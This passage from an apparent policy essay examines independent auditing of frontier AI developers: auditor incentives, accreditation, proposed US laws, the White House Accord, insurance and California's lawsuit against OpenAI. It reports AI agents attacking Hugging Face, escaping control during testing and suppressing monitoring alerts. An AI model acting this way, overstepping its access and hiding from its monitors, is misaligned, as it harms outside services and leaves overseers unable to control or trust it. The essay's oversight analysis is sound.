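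METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it uses their models for free, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. AVERI relies mainly on donations, and no donor provides a majority. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives, and an insurer that would benefit if audits became common. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* also discloses that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models.

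Refusing developers' money removes only one of an auditor's conflicts of interest. METR would lose much of its influence if companies stopped giving it access, so a company can pressure it without paying it. A foundation that considers AI extremely dangerous may prefer to fund evaluators who find danger, which would bias results in the opposite direction from a developer's payments. Having several donors who disagree with one another is better, but most people who fund this work are already worried about AI.

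Philanthropy may also be too small to pay for the audits. If an audit at the third AI Assurance Level cost $4 million a year, auditing the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would cost $24 million a year, almost four times AVERI's planned budget. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture expected to invest the equivalent of at least $400 million a year in their arrangement. Developers can easily afford good audits, so it would make sense to use their money without letting them control who gets it.

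#### When honesty pays

Repeat business gives even a well-meaning auditor a reason to soften a report. If money were the only consideration, an auditor would report bad news only when

d·L > k·R

where:

- d is the chance that somebody exposes a softened report
- L is what the auditor loses if that happens
- k is how much an honest report lowers the chance that the company hires the auditor again
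- R is what the auditor would earn from being hired again.

Suppose another contract with Alder is worth $1 million in profit and an honest report cuts the auditor's chance of getting it by 60 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor an expected $600,000. If being exposed for softening the report would lose the auditor $5 million of other business, but the chance of exposure is only 5%, softening costs an expected $250,000, so the auditor makes more money by softening. Re-examining enough audits to raise the chance of exposure to 20% would raise that expected cost to $1 million, and the auditor would then make more by reporting honestly.

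In Gujarat, random assignment brought k close to zero, and surprise visits raised d. If an auditor invented readings at ten plants, there was about an 89% chance that engineers would repeat the readings for at least one plant. The American reform left k and R mostly unchanged and sought to raise d through inspections and L through the threat of losing registration. In AI, d is currently very low because hardly anyone repeats an evaluator's work, and few people could, since they would need the same access.

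For an evaluator that charges no fee, R is the value of being given access again. This value can be large for a small organisation whose reputation, recruitment and fundraising depend on testing the newest models.

#### Staff who move to the developers

Auditing frontier AI takes both technical and governance skills, and Kahn reports that developers often hire away the few people who have both. An evaluator who hopes to work at Alder may not want to embarrass it. People also move from developers to auditors. Brundage, for example, spent seven years at OpenAI before he founded AVERI. Former employees know where problems tend to occur, but they may be too forgiving of old colleagues, or too harsh if they left angry.

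Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. The field is small, so if an evaluator's staff can't join a developer for two years after they leave, some of the best candidates will go straight to the developer. A ban limited to the companies a person has audited would deter fewer candidates and still deal with most of the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer.

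### Pooled money, accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Under an AI version of the Gujarat scheme, each developer would pay a fee into a pooled fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing. An independent body would assign auditors and pay them at a fixed rate, so Alder could no longer reward a lenient report with another contract. The experiment didn't test quite this arrangement, because the researchers raised the money themselves. Developers who supplied the money might demand seats on the body that spends it or, if the scheme were voluntary, threaten to leave.

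Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose all financial ties and use standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most convenient auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum's rule against pay that depends on findings is a weaker safeguard, because an auditor may still want to please the company in the hope of repeat business.

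They also propose an accreditation programme, which state legislatures have considered too. Auditors would qualify at different levels and in particular specialities, so a group could be accredited to test for biological risks without expertise in computer security. Accreditation gives an auditor something to lose, which raises L in the formula. But it can also protect established firms from newcomers, and an examination written in 2026 may test the wrong skills by 2028.

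The third proposal is a PCAOB for AI, a non-profit that would check auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. Brundage argues that a private body could attract experts by paying more than the government does, and that its public powers would let it impose fines. AVERI expects to do some of this checking itself, using only persuasion. It also helped write the Forum's first standard, AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". An organisation that writes standards, runs trial audits and judges other auditors would have its own conflicts of interest, and should probably give up some of those roles as the field grows.

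A new body could start small by picking a tenth of all published audits at random each year, sending a second team with the same access, and publishing where the two teams disagreed. Two honest teams may disagree because the methods are immature, so punishing an auditor for every difference would be unfair. The comparison would still show how far people can rely on an AI audit, which nobody knows at present.

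### Should developers choose their own auditors?

The best argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that few outsiders are competent to do the work. A random draw might send a team of accountants to examine a reinforcement learning run. They would miss a faulty grader, take up the engineers' time and perhaps leak the company's secrets through an unprotected laptop. Alder knows which of its risks need a biologist and which need a specialist in models' internals. It also has some reason to choose well if it wants to find its own mistakes.

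The strength of this argument depends on how scarce competent auditors are and how freely an auditor chosen by the company reports what it finds. Suppose a competent auditor finds a serious flaw 80% of the time and an incompetent one 20% of the time. If three of the ten available auditors are competent, one assigned at random will find the flaw 38% of the time. Suppose also that an assigned auditor always reports what it finds, while the company always chooses a competent auditor, who may keep quiet. The company's choice is then better for the public only if its auditor reports more than 47.5% of the serious flaws it finds. If six of the ten were competent, an auditor assigned at random would find the flaw 56% of the time, and the company's auditor would have to report more than 70% of the flaws it found to do better.

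These figures are invented, but they illustrate why letting developers choose their auditors is easier to defend in 2026 than it will be once there are more good auditors. Kahn reports that Brundage suggests increasing the supply by building mixed teams from audit firms, security testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. If no single person needs every skill, more teams will qualify.

Some selection methods also use a developer's knowledge without giving it the final say. An independent body could list five qualified teams for an audit. Alder could strike out two, for instance because they also work for Birch, and the body would choose among the other three at random. Alternatively, Alder could choose any auditor but would have to keep it for three years and give public reasons for any dismissal. That would protect the auditor for most of its term, though towards the end it would start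 to think about renewal.

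## What makes developers take part

Most AI audits so far have taken place because the developer agreed to them. A developer that would rather not be audited needs a reason to accept, which may come from its own public promises, a legislature, the courts, an insurer or a customer.

| Source of pressure | What the developer loses by refusing | How others would notice evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Reputation, and the trust of its staff | Journalists, evaluators and former employees compare its conduct with its words |
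| Statute | Money in fines, or permission to sell or use a model | A regulator demands documents or tests the model |
| Lawsuit | Damages, penalties, or freedom to run its business as it likes | The other side's lawyers obtain internal records |
| Insurance | Its cover, or a lower premium | The insurer investigates a claim and may refuse to pay |
| Procurement | The contract | The buyer checks, or an employee reports a false statement |

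### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI accepted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

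- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and oversees the repairs.

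Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The signatories promised to meet regularly and write standards together. Until those standards exist, each company can decide for itself what counts as an adequate audit.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If Alder signed and then hired a lenient auditor, its own board committee might be the only body to find out. Microsoft and Amazon also faced no obvious penalty for not signing, though Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting.

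The clearest steps since then have come from Anthropic, which admitted METR in October, and OpenAI, which linked its four November agreements to the Accord. Both had promised to admit evaluators before they signed the Accord, so it explains little of this. OpenAI has also endorsed a federal bill that would require outside reviews, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported, and Anthropic has drafted its own. A company that already pays for audits has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for them too.

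### Audit duties in Europe and the American states

The European Union comes closest to a working duty to take part. Its AI Act places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless the model is similarly safe to another that has already gone through the process, or the company looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. While evaluators are scarce, the second exception could excuse many companies.

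A developer may also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show another way that it complies with the Act, but it can't opt out of the Act itself. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, and New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. Illinois's SB 315 adds auditing. In June, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) named all three among the leading state safety laws that a federal framework should absorb.

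Two California bills took less direct routes. In its spring 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence if someone sued it for injury or property damage. The weakness is that a lenient certifier could have sold this defence to developers whose models caused harm. AB 1405, as legislators debated it in 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, and would have let the public report misconduct. It did not oblige any developer to hire an auditor.

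### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which already included a form of mandatory third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Anthropic's bill is an early private draft, and the table follows the account in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

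| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of very large models that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| What outsiders examine | Whether the developer adequately mitigates catastrophic risk | The developer and its models, regularly |
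| Who examines it | Private verifiers licensed by the government | Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce |
| What is published | Safety frameworks, and a report on each new model | Safety plans, and a report on each new model |
| Strongest sanction | The Secretary of Commerce can order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one it uses only internally | A federal judge can halt a model at the department's request |
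| Status in early December 2026 | Before a House committee | Shared with members of Congress |

The power over internal models matters for cases like the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's version sets a much higher bar for government action, requiring a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. An evaluator who found a model with the behavior seen in July would have to report it within 72 hours only if the danger counted as an "imminent enumerated risk", and the department might still have no grounds to stop the model.

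Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers who can improve their methods, and for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. But if developers may choose their verifier, competition will also reward lenient ones, as it did in Gujarat. Only a capable regulator could counter that, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set one up. Germer (2026) adds in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless developers keep records as events happen.

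Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but the full text was still pending at the end of the month. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

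The new Congress should be friendlier to binding rules. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants independent audits before developers release the most dangerous models, and wants developers to be required to give auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects that an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, which would take four Republicans. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

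### Attempts to override state law

A federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Congress has not passed such a law for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The administration has tried other ways to counter state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and so have no effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the privacy group EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state statute. None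 of these steps has repealed SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

Political pressure has had more effect. Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state's Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

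As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Under Trahan's November summary, it would instead set a minimum standard, leaving stricter state laws in place and overriding weaker ones. Only the version in the summary would let a state respond if federally licensed verifiers turned out to be lax.

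### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Liability gives developers a reason to accept audits even where no law requires them. A company that causes harm may have to pay for it, and an audit beforehand can prevent the harm and help show that the company took care. The more normal audits become, the more useful they are as evidence of care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners had them at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. A lawyer could one day make the same argument about a developer that refused an audit.

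The first big test came on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

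The complaint's statements do not all have the same standing:

- OpenAI itself accepts that its agents attacked Hugging Face and other services.
- According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.
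- The state alleges that OpenAI knew its test environment was unsafe, that it put growth before safety, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of this.

OpenAI responded that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also said it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

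The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The amount depends on what counts as a violation. In a case about pelvic implants, California's courts counted individual marketing communications as separate violations and made Johnson & Johnson pay about $300 million. A court could count OpenAI's safety statements in a similar way. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how the company operates, which could include outside monitoring.

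Bonta's suit against OpenAI may make developers more candid or less. The complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, which may discourage other developers from publishing such findings. But the complaint also criticises OpenAI for what the company withheld. The suit gives companies a reason to make fewer safety promises and to have the ones they do make checked independently.

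### Insurers and large customers

An insurer might demand an audit because it can't otherwise tell a careful developer from a careless one. Suppose half of all developers have a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, and the other half have a 3% chance. An insurer that can't distinguish them has to charge each about $20 million to cover its expected losses. A careful developer can spend $1 million on an audit and get its premium down to $10 million. Once the other careful developers have done the same, the insurer will assume that any developer without an audit is in the riskier half and charge it $30 million, so refusing an audit becomes expensive even if no law requires one.

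This depends on an audit that separates the two groups, and on developers wanting the insurance. Nobody has the accident records needed to estimate those percentages. The worst accidents could also cost more than a developer owns. Bankruptcy would cap its loss, so it has little reason to insure against the rest. Unlike AI developers, American nuclear operators must carry insurance by law, which is much of the reason their insurer's interest in INPO ratings influences them.

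Some insurers examine AI systems before covering them. Armilla, whose policies Lloyd's of London insurers underwrite, assesses a customer's model first, and a start-up called AIUC ties its cover for AI agents to audits against its own standard. These products mainly serve businesses that use chatbots and agents, where a typical loss might be a wrong refund. No insurer is publicly known to require an audit of a frontier developer's training or internal models. Several large insurers have instead asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which would leave them no reason to inspect the risks they exclude.

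Governments could use their purchasing power to get developers to take part. American agencies generally buy cloud services only after an accredited outsider has assessed their security. In November 2025 the Defense Department began to phase in outside certification for contractors that handle sensitive information, many of which had previously assessed themselves. A supplier that lies about meeting such requirements risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and gives a share to the employee who exposes the fraud.

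Assessments of how a supplier protects data don't cover whether its AI training rewarded deception, and no major government buyer is publicly known to require a check for this. A buyer could add an audit of the developer to the contract without waiting for a new law. The threat of losing the contract works best on a company that needs it, so a developer with a large consumer business could turn it down.

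### Protection for auditors and the people who talk to them

All of these pressures depend on someone inside the company telling the truth. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it. The law does not list outside evaluators, so an OpenAI engineer who tells Apollo about a faulty grader may have no protection under it unless she also tells one of the listed recipients. Since August 2026, European law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, but it too is designed mainly for reports made through internal channels or to public authorities.

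The draft Great American AI Act included a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers, Anthropic's bill would protect them, and Utah's failed bill would have let them sue. Wiblin sees signs that such protection could win enough bipartisan support to survive a veto. To help with audits, a new law would have to list accredited evaluators among the people employees may safely speak to.

Evaluators rely on their contracts for protection. Alder could sue one for breach of confidentiality after an unflattering report, and even a weak case could ruin a small non-profit. Alder could also end the evaluator's access. Financial auditors are better protected, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it illegal for a company's officers to coerce or deliberately mislead them. An AI law could copy that rule and bar lawsuits over honest findings that the evaluator published through the agreed procedure. Cantwell's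 proposed duty to give auditors access would deal with the threat of losing access, since Alder couldn't punish a critic by refusing all audits.

### The dispute over mandates

Supporters of voluntary action can point to its speed. METR and Redwood researchers started work at OpenAI on 21 July, two days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, and finished their pilot while the bill was still in committee. Methods also change too fast for a statute to describe them well. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* favors standards like those NIST writes with industry, which NIST can revise and companies are usually glad to adopt. Those companies also employ most of the people who understand the systems.

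A company that volunteers can change the terms, as OpenAI did between Altman's promise of employee-like access and the November agreements. The main worry, though, is the companies that don't volunteer. If five developers accept audits and a sixth refuses because it has cut its safety tests to catch up, the audits will miss the company that most needs one. The early record of Responsible Care suggests that a voluntary scheme can even attract members who want the good reputation without the effort. Flexibility doesn't solve this selection problem, which is the best argument for a mandate.

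An audit mandate isn't enough either, because someone must also have the power to act on a bad result. Factories in Gujarat were legally required to commission audits, but their auditors still invented readings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

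The first argument for restraint is cost. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, warned that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. However, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and most of the sum is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

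The threshold for frontier audits removes much of the concern about small firms. Training with 10²⁶ operations would take an Nvidia H100 chip roughly 70 million hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. The simplest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale, at up to $600,000, would add less than half a per cent to that cost. The bill counts the original training run together with any later "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It could therefore still cover a small company that adapts somebody else's large open model, depending on what "substantial" means. Anthropic's additional test of revenue or research spending would exclude such a company.

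Incumbents could gain in other ways. A September paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats" and of companies capturing the people who are meant to check them. The largest developers can help write the standards, and their existing auditors may be the first to get licences. The warning is fair, and it is harder to dismiss because OpenAI and Anthropic are enthusiastic about legislation. The risk is a reason to keep developers from choosing or governing the verifiers, and to license new verifiers readily, more than a reason to have no audits.

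Foreign rivals are harder to regulate. A law can cover foreign companies that sell their models in the United States or Europe, but not those that don't, and it can do little about models that anyone can download. If audits slowed American developers by several months, a Chinese competitor might catch up without facing comparable checks. But an audit that runs alongside training need not delay a release by much. Audits could also protect a lead by finding unprotected servers before a rival steals the finished model from them. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies.
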